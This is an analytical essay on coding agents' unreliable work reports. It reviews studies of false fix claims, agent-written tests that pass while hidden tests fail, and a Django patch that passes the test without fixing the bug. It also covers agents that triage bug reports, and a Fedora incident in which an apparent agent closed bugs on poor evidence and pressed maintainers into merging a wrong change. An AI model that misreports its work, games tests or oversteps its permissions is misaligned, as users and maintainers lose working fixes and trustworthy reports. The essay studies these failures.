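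None of these tasks starts from a bug report, and most take far longer than an ordinary repair. If agents reported short repairs in the same way but failed only 30% of them, a report of success without caveats would lower the chance that the repair had failed from 30% to about 23%. Most such reports would be correct, but mainly because most repairs succeeded.

Lack of time explains few of the false reports. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the models the typical failed step ended with more than an hour left. Some agents stopped after seeing evidence of a fault. With more than three hours left, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation required zero, and accepted it because the code from the previous release did the same.

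### When the agent's own tests pass

Agents often cite passing tests when they report success, but they may have written those tests themselves. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such tests with hidden ones. Ten agents built 73 features in two to ten stages, without seeing the hidden results. The agent's last test passed in about 74% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The rate was 50.4% for all stages and 45.2% for those where the agent's last test had failed, so the agent's own test result was almost no help in predicting the hidden result.

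A passing test was even less reliable when the agent had failed the previous stage. Only 24.5% of the stages that followed a failure and ended with a passing test also passed the hidden tests. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

The main weakness of the agents' tests was that they expected the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests passed and covered every requirement, yet the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the specification plainly stated the behaviour that the code first got wrong. In another 12, the correct behaviour followed from the specifications, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. An agent that misreads a requirement will often write a test with the same misreading, and that test will pass.

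Zeng and colleagues saw the same problem and found that in successful runs, agents more often checked their work against something they had not written. One agent ran an independent test suite for a security protocol and fixed the errors it revealed. Another compared an upgraded program with the original and noticed that two web requests behaved differently. For a bug report, the natural outside check is to reproduce the user's failure before the edit and try to reproduce it again afterwards.

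Even that check can mislead. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an example involving a bug in Django. Programs often hold output back briefly, and a command called "flush" sends it on immediately. In one part of Django, this command did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls "flush", writes more text, and checks whether a flush has reached the underlying output. One agent left the broken command alone and made every write trigger a flush. The test failed before this edit and passed after it, and the agent reported a fix.

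When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and called the flush command by itself, the command still did nothing. The patch also introduced an error for outputs that accept text but have no flush command. A second model fixed the bug correctly, but both patches passed the official test. So an agent can run a fail-to-pass test before and after its change, report both results accurately, and still be wrong that it has fixed the bug.

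In another of Gao's cases, the agent claimed a fix without any test results. Its edit to Django used a name it hadn't imported. The test program relied on the edited function, so it crashed before running either of the two sets of tests the agent had requested. Gao then started the test program with the original function and restored the agent's version before the tests began. The tests for the bug ran and failed. A different model blocked the tests on the same bug three times but never claimed to have fixed it.

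These two cases come from 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks with two fairly small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. They show how a false claim can arise but not how often, and larger models may make such mistakes less often. Gao also ran a controlled experiment on how models read test records, some of which were deliberately missing. All 122 verdicts that the models delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated a fact about the test run and another 11 claimed more than the task allowed, for a total of 22%.

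Tests supplied by the user have limits too, especially when there are only a few. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build other agents from a written description and two example cases. Runs that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples produced agents that averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. *AgentSWE* lists unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures. Building an entire agent is much harder than repairing one bug, so the gap should be smaller for repairs. But a bug report also often gives a single example of a wider fault. In the calendar program, a fix that handles only 02:30 on 25 October 2026 would satisfy the Berlin user's example but fail the following year.

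### What a false report costs the user

Yang and colleagues followed 286 disputed cases from the first false report to the last activity that dealt with it. On average, the user sent 4.3 more messages and the agent and its tools worked for 12.7 minutes. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

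These times leave out the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, when the user might be reading, testing or waiting, so how much time users lost is unknown. But some of the recorded work would have been necessary even with an honest report. The agent that pushed the change to the wrong repository would still have had to find the right one and push the change there. An accurate report would have saved the user from discovering the problem and arguing about it.

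Users also sounded less happy in these cases. A language model labelled 40% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions. The figure was still 31% after the researchers removed the first objection in each case. But they did not match the two groups by how well the work was going, and a program that still doesn't run would annoy people even if the agent had been honest about it.

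In Tang and colleagues' study, among complaints of all kinds that ended in a visible resolution, agents corrected themselves in 3% and needed an objection from the developer in 91%. These figures may understate how often agents correct themselves, because the study included only episodes in which a developer had objected or corrected something. An agent that withdrew a false claim before the developer replied would usually not appear in the data.

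### Finding false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a work report with the records of the work. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence for each, and explains its verdict. It uses their four categories as a guide to the kinds of error to look for. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

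They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. They published the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 (2%) | 78 (4%) |

FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims, compared with 80.42% for the simple question. It correctly flagged a claim that a list had "infinite scroll" when the list actually had a button for loading more entries. One of its false alarms was about a file that a standard installation command normally creates. The agent had run the command successfully, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had then checked for the file.

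About one checkable claim in five was unfaithful, and the unfaithful claims were concentrated in a few reports. Reports with one or two account for at most 148 of the 484 unfaithful claims, so more than two thirds came from the 57 reports with three or more. A reader who finds several false claims in a report therefore has reason to suspect its other claims too.

FaithDetector's real accuracy may be lower than these scores suggest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels may share errors with the detector, which would make some of its mistakes count as correct. FaithDetector also checks only the records and does not run the program. Gao's flush patch came with a real test that passed, so a check of the records alone could easily accept the agent's claim. Such a detector is better suited to finding unsupported claims than faults that don't appear in the records.

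### Claims that the bug is not there

None of these studies separately counts how often agents say "could not reproduce" or "already fixed". Yang and colleagues categorize claims by how they differ from the records, so a false claim that a bug is absent could fall into several categories. Tang and colleagues would probably count it as a wrong diagnosis of the project, a category that also covers many other errors and appeared in 11.56% of their episodes. In most of the benchmark tasks, the agent has to build or change something, so there is no reported bug whose existence it could deny.

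One of Tang and colleagues' examples comes close to a false absence claim. A developer pasted in errors from a failed build on Netlify, a web hosting service. The agent replied that the source files named in the errors did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated settings at Netlify. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors from the same files. The agent had attributed the problem to something outside the code, as a triager does when closing a report as "works for me", and the developer spent time on workarounds instead of the reported errors.

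The closest measurement comes from FeatureArc, where 367 stages ended with the agent's own test failing. Wang and colleagues found that in 321 of them (87.5%), the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or older than its changes. In only 23 of those 321 did it check by running the same test on the code it had started from. Developers do something similar when they close a bug report because they remember fixing the fault.

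Many of the dismissals may have been correct, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests. The agents also accepted that something had failed and denied only that they had caused it. The result shows that agents often dismiss failures without a simple check, but neither it nor FixedBench shows how often they deny that a reported bug exists.

It's hard to guess how often agents wrongly say that a bug doesn't exist in ordinary use. A user who has just seen a program crash will probably object if the agent says there is no crash, so such claims should show up among the complaints. But if the failure is intermittent, or if somebody else reported it, the user may accept the agent's answer, close the report and stop looking. After a false claim of a fix, the user would at least have a change to test.

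No one has measured how often agents in ordinary use wrongly say that a reported bug is absent. To estimate this, researchers could collect sessions in which an agent made that claim, then run the same version of the program to check whether the bug was there. SWE-chat is poorly suited to this because, as Yang and colleagues note, its transcripts don't contain enough information to restore the original environments. Suitable logs would have to include the exact code, the installed software and settings such as the time zone.

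## Agents that close other people's bug reports

Some projects now use agents to triage bug reports that other people filed. The agents investigate the reports and either recommend closing them or close them outright. When an agent wrongly denies a bug in a private session, its user can object at once. On a public tracker, the same mistake removes the report from the list maintainers work from, and the person who filed it may have left years ago.

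Projects differ widely in the evidence they require before closing a bug report. The agent used by Next.js, a framework for building websites, searches for a fix and can test several versions of the software. Scripts in Anthropic's claude-code repository close reports without running the program. Neither project appears to have published an error rate for its closures.

### What the Next.js agent has to find

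The Next.js team first used a timer to close inactive bug reports. According to *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026), the team had 3,109 open reports in January 2025, when it began marking reports as stale after two years without activity, later 18 months, and closing them after a grace period. This helped reduce the number of open reports to 2,244 by 10 August 2026. Although the timer was far longer than the usual 60 days, it also closed some reports that the team should have kept, because it couldn't distinguish fixed bugs from real ones that nobody had revisited.

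The team then built a research agent named closability. For each report, the agent starts in a fresh sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with the Next.js code and a browser. It reads the discussion and searches for related reports, code changes and releases. When needed, it tries to reproduce the bug on the reporter's version, the latest stable release and "canary" (the newest development build). It then looks for evidence against its own conclusion. Finally, it returns a summary, its sources, a reason for closing and a confidence score.

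A failed reproduction alone is not enough for the agent to recommend closing a report. A high score requires strong current evidence for closing and no credible evidence against it. In Hernanz's example, a report of a crash scores 86 out of 100. The agent had found a merged fix, and the crash no longer occurred on a recent canary build.

Running a test on the reporter's version can show that the test cannot detect the bug. In a sandbox set to UTC, the Berlin export would look correct even on the version where the user saw the fault, so the agent could not conclude that the bug had gone. Hernanz does not say in how many investigations the agent tested the old version, or how often the failure appeared there.

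The agent also makes lack of time, the best excuse for a hasty attempt, less convincing. Investigations with GPT-5.6 Luna took 30 minutes on average, and the team ran up to 200 at once. At 30 minutes each, 2,244 reports would take one person about 1,120 hours, or 28 weeks of full-time work.

The agent had no power to close anything. It could not write to GitHub, and the team told it to ignore any instructions in the reports, since an outsider could plant text there to manipulate it. Maintainers read the evidence behind every result and made the decisions. By 4 September they had closed 1,462 issues, including some outside this review, and 995 remained open. The agent assigned these reasons:

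| Reason | Issues closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | 543 | 37% |
| Duplicate | 278 | 19% |
| Expected behaviour | 237 | 16% |
| No longer reproducible | 89 | 6% |
| Unsupported or obsolete | 66 | 5% |
| Other | 249 | 17% |

Only 89 closures had "no longer reproducible" as their main reason, so most errors, if there are any, are probably in closures made for other reasons. The largest group is bugs that someone had already fixed, as in the studies of WORKSFORME reports. To close these correctly, the agent has to match a fix to a report and notice if the fix is incomplete. Agents in FixedBench were bad at noticing incomplete fixes.

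The maintainers' review would catch only some of these errors. According to Hernanz, most reviews consisted of reading the agent's summary and checking the sources it had gathered. A maintainer can spot a cited fix that belongs to a different bug this way, but is less likely to think of a condition that the agent never tried, because it won't be in the summary. Hernanz does not report how many recommendations the maintainers rejected, which would be a useful measure of the agent's mistakes.

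### Why three reopened issues are weak evidence

When a maintainer closes an eligible Next.js issue, a bot posts a comment inviting people to ask within 14 days for it to be reopened. The issue reopens automatically if the request comes from the reporter or from someone who commented before the closure. By 4 September, only three of the 1,462 issues were open again. Hernanz takes this as a sign that the team got most of the decisions right.

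They may well have, but the 99.8% is weak evidence for that. The closures took place over the 25 days from 10 August, so any issue closed after 21 August had been closed for less than 14 days when the team counted. If the maintainers worked at a steady pace, that was more than half of the issues. Anyone who objects after the 14 days has to file a new issue, which doesn't count as a reopening, so errors found later may never appear in the figure.

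The larger problem is that reporters have to notice the closure, still care about the bug and reply. Many of these reports were old, and the reporters may have since found a workaround, changed jobs or moved to another framework. Someone who no longer has the affected project can't easily check whether the bug is still there.

The number of reopened issues depends on how many closures were wrong and what share of those somebody contests. If people contest half of the wrong closures, three reopenings suggest about six errors, or 0.4% of the total. If they contest one in ten, three reopenings would suggest about 30 errors (2%), and if they contest one in fifty, about 150 (10%). Nobody knows the real share, so the three reopenings could reflect anything from excellent to mediocre accuracy.

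The team could measure the error rate by asking maintainers to test 200 randomly chosen closed issues without seeing the agent's findings. If careful tests found no live bugs, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%.

Closing more issues, or closing them faster, doesn't show that the closures were right, because a project can do either by fixing more bugs or by dismissing more reports. Syme reports in *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance* that an agent working across 13 open-source repositories contributed to 578 closed issues, and that the typical project closed issues eight times as fast as before. He found that the most important factor was how quickly human maintainers made decisions.

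### Closing without a maintainer

The Next.js team has since begun letting agents close the clearest cases themselves. Every Monday, the research agent examines up to 100 open issues with no activity for at least 30 days, starting with those it has never reviewed. If it scores an issue 80 or more, a second agent searches for reasons to keep the issue open. If both agents recommend closing it, the second agent chooses the reason and writes the comment, and a separate program posts the comment and closes the issue. The team set an initial limit of 25 closures a week.

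That limit is low enough for maintainers to check the results, but at 25 a week the agents could still close 1,300 issues a year. If 2% of those closures were wrong, the agents would dismiss 26 live bugs. The three reopenings are even less reassuring here, because maintainers had reviewed the agent's earlier recommendations.

A second agent adds protection if it runs its own tests under different conditions. If it mainly reads the first agent's findings, it may accept them too easily, as agents did when Li and colleagues gave them another agent's unfinished work. Hernanz says the second agent looks for opposing evidence but doesn't say whether it runs the software again. He also doesn't compare the confidence scores with known outcomes, so a score of 80 should not be read as an 80% chance that closing the report is right.

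ClawSweeper, which maintains the issue tracker of the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, appears to have a lower standard for closing bugs it cannot reproduce. Remote OpenClaw's *How ClawSweeper Closes OpenClaw Issues Without Closing the Wrong Things* lists five permitted reasons for closing an item. One is that the bug "cannot be reproduced" on the current code. The Next.js agent would not close a report for that reason alone. Another is that the issue is more than 60 days old and lacks enough data to verify the bug.

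Remote OpenClaw praises the published list because contributors can check whether the bot is following its rules. That is an advantage, but a bot can follow its rules and still be wrong, as the triager was in the Berlin example.

ClawSweeper has other safeguards. Open Skill Index's *clawsweeper-issue-triage* describes a process that writes a separate record for each item and only proposes closures unless someone turns on a setting to apply them. The bot never automatically closes items filed by the project's owners, members or collaborators. This exemption protects the people who could most easily get a wrong closure reversed. Outsiders have less influence, and the Microsoft data suggested that inexperienced reporters are less likely to argue.

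### Agents that investigate before a person decides

Metabase, which makes open-source data analysis software, uses an agent only to reproduce bugs. *Meet Repro-Bot, our GitHub issue triage agent* (Voxland, 2026) describes how it works. An employee first checks a report for suspicious instructions and adds a label that starts the agent. Repro-Bot works out which version and databases the reporter used, sets up a test environment and follows the steps. The team also told it things a newcomer wouldn't know, such as that users can create a pivot table in two ways that run different code.

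Repro-Bot then compares the result with the reported behaviour. If the comparison is inconclusive, it tries again, up to three attempts in total. If it reproduces the bug, it writes a failing test for a developer to use when fixing it. The team originally wanted the agent to fix the bug as well, but found that the wider task gave it more ways to go wrong.

When Repro-Bot can't reproduce a bug, it writes a report of what it tried and where it got stuck, and posts it to Linear, which Metabase uses to plan development. The issue stays open until a person decides what to do. Voxland considers these reports useful because developers don't have to repeat the agent's failed attempts and can ask the reporter for missing details sooner. The team has also used the agent's findings to clear old issues that developers had already fixed.

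Voxland acknowledges that Repro-Bot sometimes fails to reproduce a bug and sometimes reports reproducing one when it hasn't, but he doesn't say how often either happens. Metabase prevents the agent's report from being copied to GitHub. In the Berlin case, the developers would see that the agent had tested in UTC, but the user who could recognise the problem would find out only if a developer told her.

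Astro, another framework for building websites, involves the reporter more directly. In Phillips, in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count to zero*, one of its maintainers describes a system that splits the work between four subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own tasks:

1. The first tries to reproduce the bug from an example that the reporter supplied.
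2. The second adds logging to the code to find the cause.
3. The third reads tests, comments and documentation to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or intended.
4. The fourth turns the reproduction into failing tests and writes a fix.

Astro's team separated these steps to counter what Phillips describes as a frequent bias towards forcing a solution when there may be no bug. This resembles the action bias in FixedBench. An agent whose only task is to reproduce a fault has less reason to edit the code, and can finish by reporting that the fault did not appear. The approach is sensible, but Phillips does not compare it with a single agent doing all four steps, so its effect is unknown. The subagents also share their findings through one report, so a mistake in the first step can cause errors in the other three.

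When the agents produce a fix, the system publishes a preview release that the reporter can install. It posts the findings, full logs and instructions to the issue. If the reporter confirms that the preview works, the system opens a pull request. The reporter's confirmation is much better evidence than a test the agent wrote, because the reporter tries the change in the project where the failure occurred. In the calendar example, a preview that only added quotation marks around titles would fail on the user's computer in Berlin, whatever time zone the agent had used.

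A fix can break something else even if the reporter confirms that it works. Astro's agents repeatedly changed one condition in the code that updates a page while a developer is working on it. The change fixed the reported bug but broke other, untested behaviour. The agents stopped making this change after the maintainers added a comment explaining the condition.

The team reduced its open issues from more than 200 to about 30 over several months, without closing reports for inactivity. Phillips does not say how many of the closed issues had a confirmed fix, or what happens when the first subagent can't reproduce a bug. The preview protects users against a bad fix, but a user whose bug the agents couldn't reproduce has nothing to install and test. That case needs a different safeguard, such as asking the reporter about their environment before closing the issue.

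### The apparent agent on Fedora's tracker

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality-assurance team wrote to a contributor and copied two public Fedora mailing lists. The contributor's account seemed to be running "some kind of agentic AI system" on the project's bug tracker. The account had assigned itself dozens of bugs in packages its owner did not maintain, and had closed others on very poor evidence.

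Some of those closures used the label NOTABUG and had comments that Williamson thought were clearly written by a language model. Several comments more or less repeated the reporter's description and gave no reason to believe the software was working correctly. Another confidently blamed a computer's firmware and told the reporter to install a driver, advice that Williamson considered difficult and potentially problematic.

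The account closed other bugs as soon as it had submitted a fix to the upstream project, or when that project accepted one. Even an accepted fix doesn't reach Fedora's users until Fedora adds it to its own package. The correct status for a proposed fix was POST. Williamson explained that a bug should close only after the repaired package has reached Fedora's stable release, preferably after testing.

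The account also persuaded maintainers of Anaconda, Fedora's installer, to merge an incorrect change. When they objected, it kept replying with generated justifications until a maintainer gave in. A member of the Anaconda team wrote that the contributor had seemed new and eager at first, and that the replies were odd but plausible. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the team reversed the change, but two related changes had already been released in version 45.5.

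The account holder told Williamson that someone had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the activity. Williamson had doubts because the GitHub account that the man called his official one was an hour old, and his latest emails did not read like his earlier ones. Williamson did not know whether the explanation was true, the man had controlled the agent all along, or an attacker was still writing from the man's accounts.

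It's FOSS presents the compromise as fact. LWN's more careful report, whose opening appears in Tux Machines' *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), described an "allegedly rogue agent" with an unknown motive and added that Fedora had revoked the account's group privileges. The claim that an agent was responsible also rests on the style and pattern of the activity, since nobody published the agent's own records. Williamson had found nothing "outright *malicious*", although the Anaconda developer pointed out that a patient attacker could also start by winning trust with harmless contributions.

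The closures broke Fedora's rules, whoever was responsible. They also took human time to undo. Williamson reviewed all of the account's tracker activity since January and corrected each affected bug. The earliest suspicious change dated from 7 April, and regular activity began on 12 May, about two weeks before his message. He didn't count how many of the closed reports described live bugs, so an error rate can't be calculated from the incident.

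Williamson asked that an agent not change a bug's status unless a person with relevant knowledge had reviewed the decision. Next.js enforced a similar rule during its main review by giving its agent no permission to close issues. Fedora's tracker did not enforce such a rule, because it let the account close bugs in packages that its owner did not maintain.

Fedora later responded by tightening account security. Another LWN summary, in Tux Machines' *Distributions and Operating Systems Leftovers* (2026), reports that within about three months Fedora will require a second login step from "provenpackagers", a group of trusted package maintainers. This makes those accounts harder to take over, but it would not stop an authorised user's agent from closing bugs on the same evidence.

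### Automatic closure in the claude-code repository

Anthropic collects public bug reports about Claude Code, its coding agent, in a GitHub repository called claude-code. Several automated programs label and close the issues there. As the files stood in May 2026, Anthropic used five labels that start a countdown to closure:

| Label | Days until closure | Automatic message to the reporter |
|---|---|---|
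| invalid | 3 | The issue doesn't appear to be about Claude Code |
| needs-repro | 7 | "We weren't able to reproduce this", followed by a request for steps |
| needs-info | 7 | A request for the version, operating system and any logs |
| stale | 14 | The issue has been inactive |
| autoclose | 14 | The issue will close automatically |

A model assigns at least some of these labels. A third-party summary of Anthropic's *Triage GitHub issues with body-first evidence checks and constrained label operations* describes a command that has Claude Code read an issue, decide whether it concerns the product, check for duplicates and apply labels from a permitted list. The summary doesn't mention any attempt to reproduce the bug.

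This makes the needs-repro message questionable. A script posts it whenever an issue receives the label, so a reporter can read that "we" failed to reproduce her bug when nobody tried. She would get the same message if a maintainer had made a genuine attempt before adding the label. Asking only for reproduction steps would avoid the problem. The closing comment is more accurate because the reason it gives is that the issue still needs those steps.

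A script that Anthropic calls "sweep" closes the issues without running Claude Code to look for the bug. It adds the stale label to issues that have been inactive for 14 days, unless they have an assignee or at least ten thumbs-up reactions. When a label's countdown ends, the script closes the issue as "not planned" and invites the reporter to open a new one. It leaves open any issue that has at least ten thumbs-up reactions or a human comment posted after the label was added.

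These rules don't exempt confirmed bugs. If the calendar project used them, the Berlin report would become stale on 24 November, 14 days after the maintainer confirmed it, and close on 8 December. Under the settings in the earlier example, it would have stayed open until 23 January. Ten thumbs-up reactions would keep it open, but the count depends on how many people notice the report and react, so a rare fault that destroys data could easily get fewer than ten.

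An earlier version of the script also closed issues after people had answered its warnings. Anthropic fixed this in early 2026. According to the commit message, the script had checked only when an issue was labeled and ignored later comments, so it closed issues that were still active. The fix added the check for human comments and extended the protection for popular issues from feature requests to all issues. A Claude model is listed as a co-author of the change. Another update in the same period added the automatic messages, because reporters had previously seen an unexplained label and then a closure days later.

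Duplicates go through a separate process. A summary of Anthropic's *Find likely duplicate GitHub issues through parallel search and evidence filtering* describes a command that runs several searches at once, removes false matches and posts links to probable duplicates. The most detailed account of what happens next is azkore's *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (2026), but Claude Opus 4.6 researched and wrote it, so its claims need checking against the repository. According to that account, a program closes the issue three days after the duplicate comment unless its author reacts with a thumbs-down, and another program locks closed issues after seven days.

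If that description is right, the process can leave an unfixed bug with no open report. While a bug is unfixed, closing a duplicate report is reasonable only if the other report stays open and contains the useful details. According to the analysis, new reports sometimes match old ones that have already been closed and locked. The analysis also lists 10,069 closed issues with the duplicate label and only 11 closed under needs-repro. Even if these counts are only roughly correct, mistaken duplicate matches could matter far more than mistaken claims that a bug can't be reproduced.

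According to the same analysis, Claude Code receives about 2,000 new issues a week, compared with 36 at Next.js, which explains why Anthropic automates so much of the work. But at the Next.js average of 30 minutes per issue, investigating all 2,000 would take 1,000 hours of agent time a week, or six agents running continuously. Reproducing faults in Claude Code may be slower, since many could depend on the user's computer or on a long session with the model. Maintainers would also have far more results to review than the Next.js team did, and expanding that review may be harder than adding agents.

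## The case that agents imitate issue-tracker text

Public issue trackers supply both tasks for coding agents and training text for the models inside them. Corpus imitation would mean that a model learned from this text to dismiss bug reports, or to call bugs fixed, without checking. Developers of open models have trained on millions of issue threads, and one of these models answered a bug report with an unexplained verdict. But nobody appears to have shown that such a habit lasts through later training, or that it causes this behavior in coding agents.

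The argument needs five things to be true:

1. The training data contains comments that close bug reports.
2. A model learns from them to continue a bug report with a verdict.
3. The habit survives supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
4. An agent session triggers the habit, although a session looks quite unlike a tracker thread.
5. The result is the behaviour that researchers observe, namely unverified fix claims and false absence claims.

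This argument has five steps, so it can be weak even if each step is plausible. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

### Issue threads in open training sets

The best-documented case is StarCoder, a code model from BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) lists the model's training data by source. About 30.9 million conversations from GitHub issues and pull requests made up 7% of the mix, nearly as much as all the Python code (8%). BigCode also published the conversations as a separate 54 GB dataset.

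Before training, the researchers removed text that email programs add to replies, dropped issues with a message under 200 characters, and cut the middle out of very long comments. They deleted comments from accounts that looked like bots, which removed 17% of all events. They kept conversations between two or more people and shorter ones by a single person, but removed any that were not in English. The Berlin report and the triager's "works for me" would probably have passed all these filters.

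For the next version, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) separated issues from pull requests. Issues contributed 11 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) and pull requests 20 billion, about 1% and 2% of the distinct text used for the largest model. The share of issues is lower than before partly because it no longer includes pull request conversations and partly because the whole training set had grown about fourfold.

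Some later open datasets concentrate on changes to code. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a model whose training included 74 million commits from 140,000 well-maintained repositories, about 100 billion tokens. Given a commit message and some context, such as the project's README and a few relevant files, the model is trained to predict which files changed and how. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) starts from 16.4 million pull requests and turns those that pass its filters into examples with a title, a description, the original code, the edits and any useful comments. It drops comments of fewer than 20 characters unless they belong to a code review, so a comment that said only "Works for me" (12 characters) would be dropped outside a review.

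Much less is known about the models behind most commercial agents. Lozhkov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose how they had built them, and that several companies had released a model's weights without its training data. No comparable breakdown appears to be public for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the studies of agent behaviour. Their developers may well have trained them on GitHub threads, which are public, plentiful and full of technical explanation, but this is a guess. It is also unknown how much of this text they used or how they filtered it.

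### What is left of the reason for closing

In both StarCoder datasets, one marker opens an issue, another precedes each comment, and a third shows that somebody closed the issue, but not why. According to GitHub's *issue event types*, a closing event in GitHub's own records can identify the commit that closed the issue. The StarCoder format has no field for that commit or for labels such as "wontfix".

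A repaired bug, a refused request and a failed reproduction therefore all end with the same marker, and the model can distinguish them only by the comments. If the calendar project had used GitHub, the model would read the Berlin user's report, then "works for me" from a second person, then the marker. If the triager had closed the report without commenting, the marker would directly follow the report, as it would if someone had fixed the bug without commenting.

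Nobody appears to have counted how many of these threads end with a failure to reproduce. Counts of WORKSFORME closures come mostly from Bugzilla trackers, where the label makes them easy to find, and GitHub projects may differ. If one conversation in a hundred ended that way, StarCoder's training data would have contained about 300,000 examples. Comments that close bug reports are almost certainly in the training data of these open models, but their number and accuracy are unknown.

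### A model that answers a bug report

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues published one example of how their model continues an issue thread. They gave it the opening of an issue in which a user was training a text classifier with the transformers software library and got an error because the graphics card had run out of memory. The model wrote a reply in which a second user began, "This is not an issue with transformers", and told the first user to free some memory or process less data at a time.

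This is the kind of verdict that maintainers label INVALID or NOTABUG. The model had not run anything or seen any code. It had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the reply probably came from threads and similar text in its training data. The example makes it plausible that models learn to answer bug reports with verdicts.

It is also a single example that the researchers chose to show what the format can do. They didn't measure how often the model dismissed a report, asked for details or proposed a repair. The advice was reasonable, because this error usually means that the user's job is too big for the card. A maintainer might have given the same answer without reproducing anything. To find out whether the model had a habit of dismissing reports, researchers would have to give it many reports of real and imaginary faults and see whether its verdicts differed between the two.

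### Learning the verdict without the work

The imitation explanation is most plausible because issue threads leave out the testing behind a closure. The triager in the Berlin example followed the steps twice, on two builds, but wrote only a three-word comment. A model trained on that thread gets the report and the conclusion but not the runs in between. It could learn when maintainers tend to write "works for me" without learning that they normally try the program first.

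Neither StarCoder paper makes this inference, but their methods make it more credible. When a comment ran past 100 lines, the researchers cut out its middle and kept the last 20 lines. People often paste logs and scripts into long comments, so this step would remove parts of the work more often than short verdicts. Lozhkov and colleagues also excluded pull requests that nobody had approved or merged. That is a sensible way to avoid bad code, but it removes many cases in which a contributor claimed a fix and a reviewer showed that it didn't work, leaving mostly claims that somebody accepted.

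Another of the StarCoder examples involves computational notebooks, documents that combine text, code and the output of that code. Because the training data included the output, the model could write output for code that nobody had run. In one case the input described a test of a function called "is_prime" and listed four calls to it, with 3, 4, 29 and 33, but did not include the function itself. The model wrote true, false, true, false, which is what a correct function would return. If the function had contained a bug, the natural continuation would still have been those four values, but they would have been wrong.

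A model could make a similar mistake about a bug report. Suppose maintainers close 60% of vague crash reports in a project as "cannot reproduce". A model that predicts their comments well might give the same verdict for about 60% of such reports. Its overall rate would look sensible, but it would have no evidence about any particular crash. If it wrote "I could not reproduce this" without trying, the statement would be false, even though it is true when a triager has tried and failed.

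A coding agent sees real output, so unlike a model completing an issue thread, it does not need to invent a result. Fine-tuning on records of whole tasks can also supply the steps missing from issue threads. The inference that agents imitate issue-tracker text therefore applies best to the final work report, which the agent can write without checking it against the output.

### Whether the habit would last

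No published experiment appears to have traced a dismissive or overconfident habit from tracker text through the later stages of training. The StarCoder work is slight evidence that later training can change such habits. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes answered short programming exercises with effectively empty solutions, such as a comment with instructions to insert code. Every other model they evaluated did this too. They don't give a reason, but a likely one is that public repositories contain many unfinished exercises.

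The researchers then placed a file name and a comment before each exercise, suggesting that the file contained the correct solution. StarCoder's success rate rose from 33.6% to 40.8%, though they also used a slightly different randomness setting, so the added text may not account for the whole gain. The added text apparently made the model more likely to write the kind of code found in a solutions file. This supports the idea that a model can learn several habits from its training text and that context determines which one appears.

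But the same prefix had a negligible effect on StarCoderBase, an earlier stage of the same model. The later model differs only in having been trained on another 35 billion tokens of Python, 3.5% of the amount StarCoderBase had already processed. If so little training can change how a model responds to a cue, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could plausibly weaken, remove or strengthen a habit learned from issue threads, though this example doesn't show which.

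It is equally uncertain whether an agent session would trigger the habit. Like a thread, a session contains a bug report and ends with a message about what happened to it, but between the report and that message are the harness's instructions, files, commands and their output. StarCoder produced its verdict when prompted in the exact format of its training threads, whereas modern agents receive reports in a quite different format. Nobody appears to have tested whether making a session look more like a thread increases the number of false claims.

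### Tests as an imitated practice

The closest study concerns a good habit, writing tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tests that agents write help them repair bugs, or whether agents mainly mimic a familiar practice. They ran six models from late 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The harness, mini-SWE-agent, let the models run shell commands. It had no special tool or required step for testing, though its prompt recommended testing edge cases.

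| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 89.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.4% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files in only three of its 500 tasks but solved almost as many tasks as the best model. Each model wrote tests about as often in the tasks it failed as in those it solved. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote them in 79% of the tasks it failed and 84% of those it solved.

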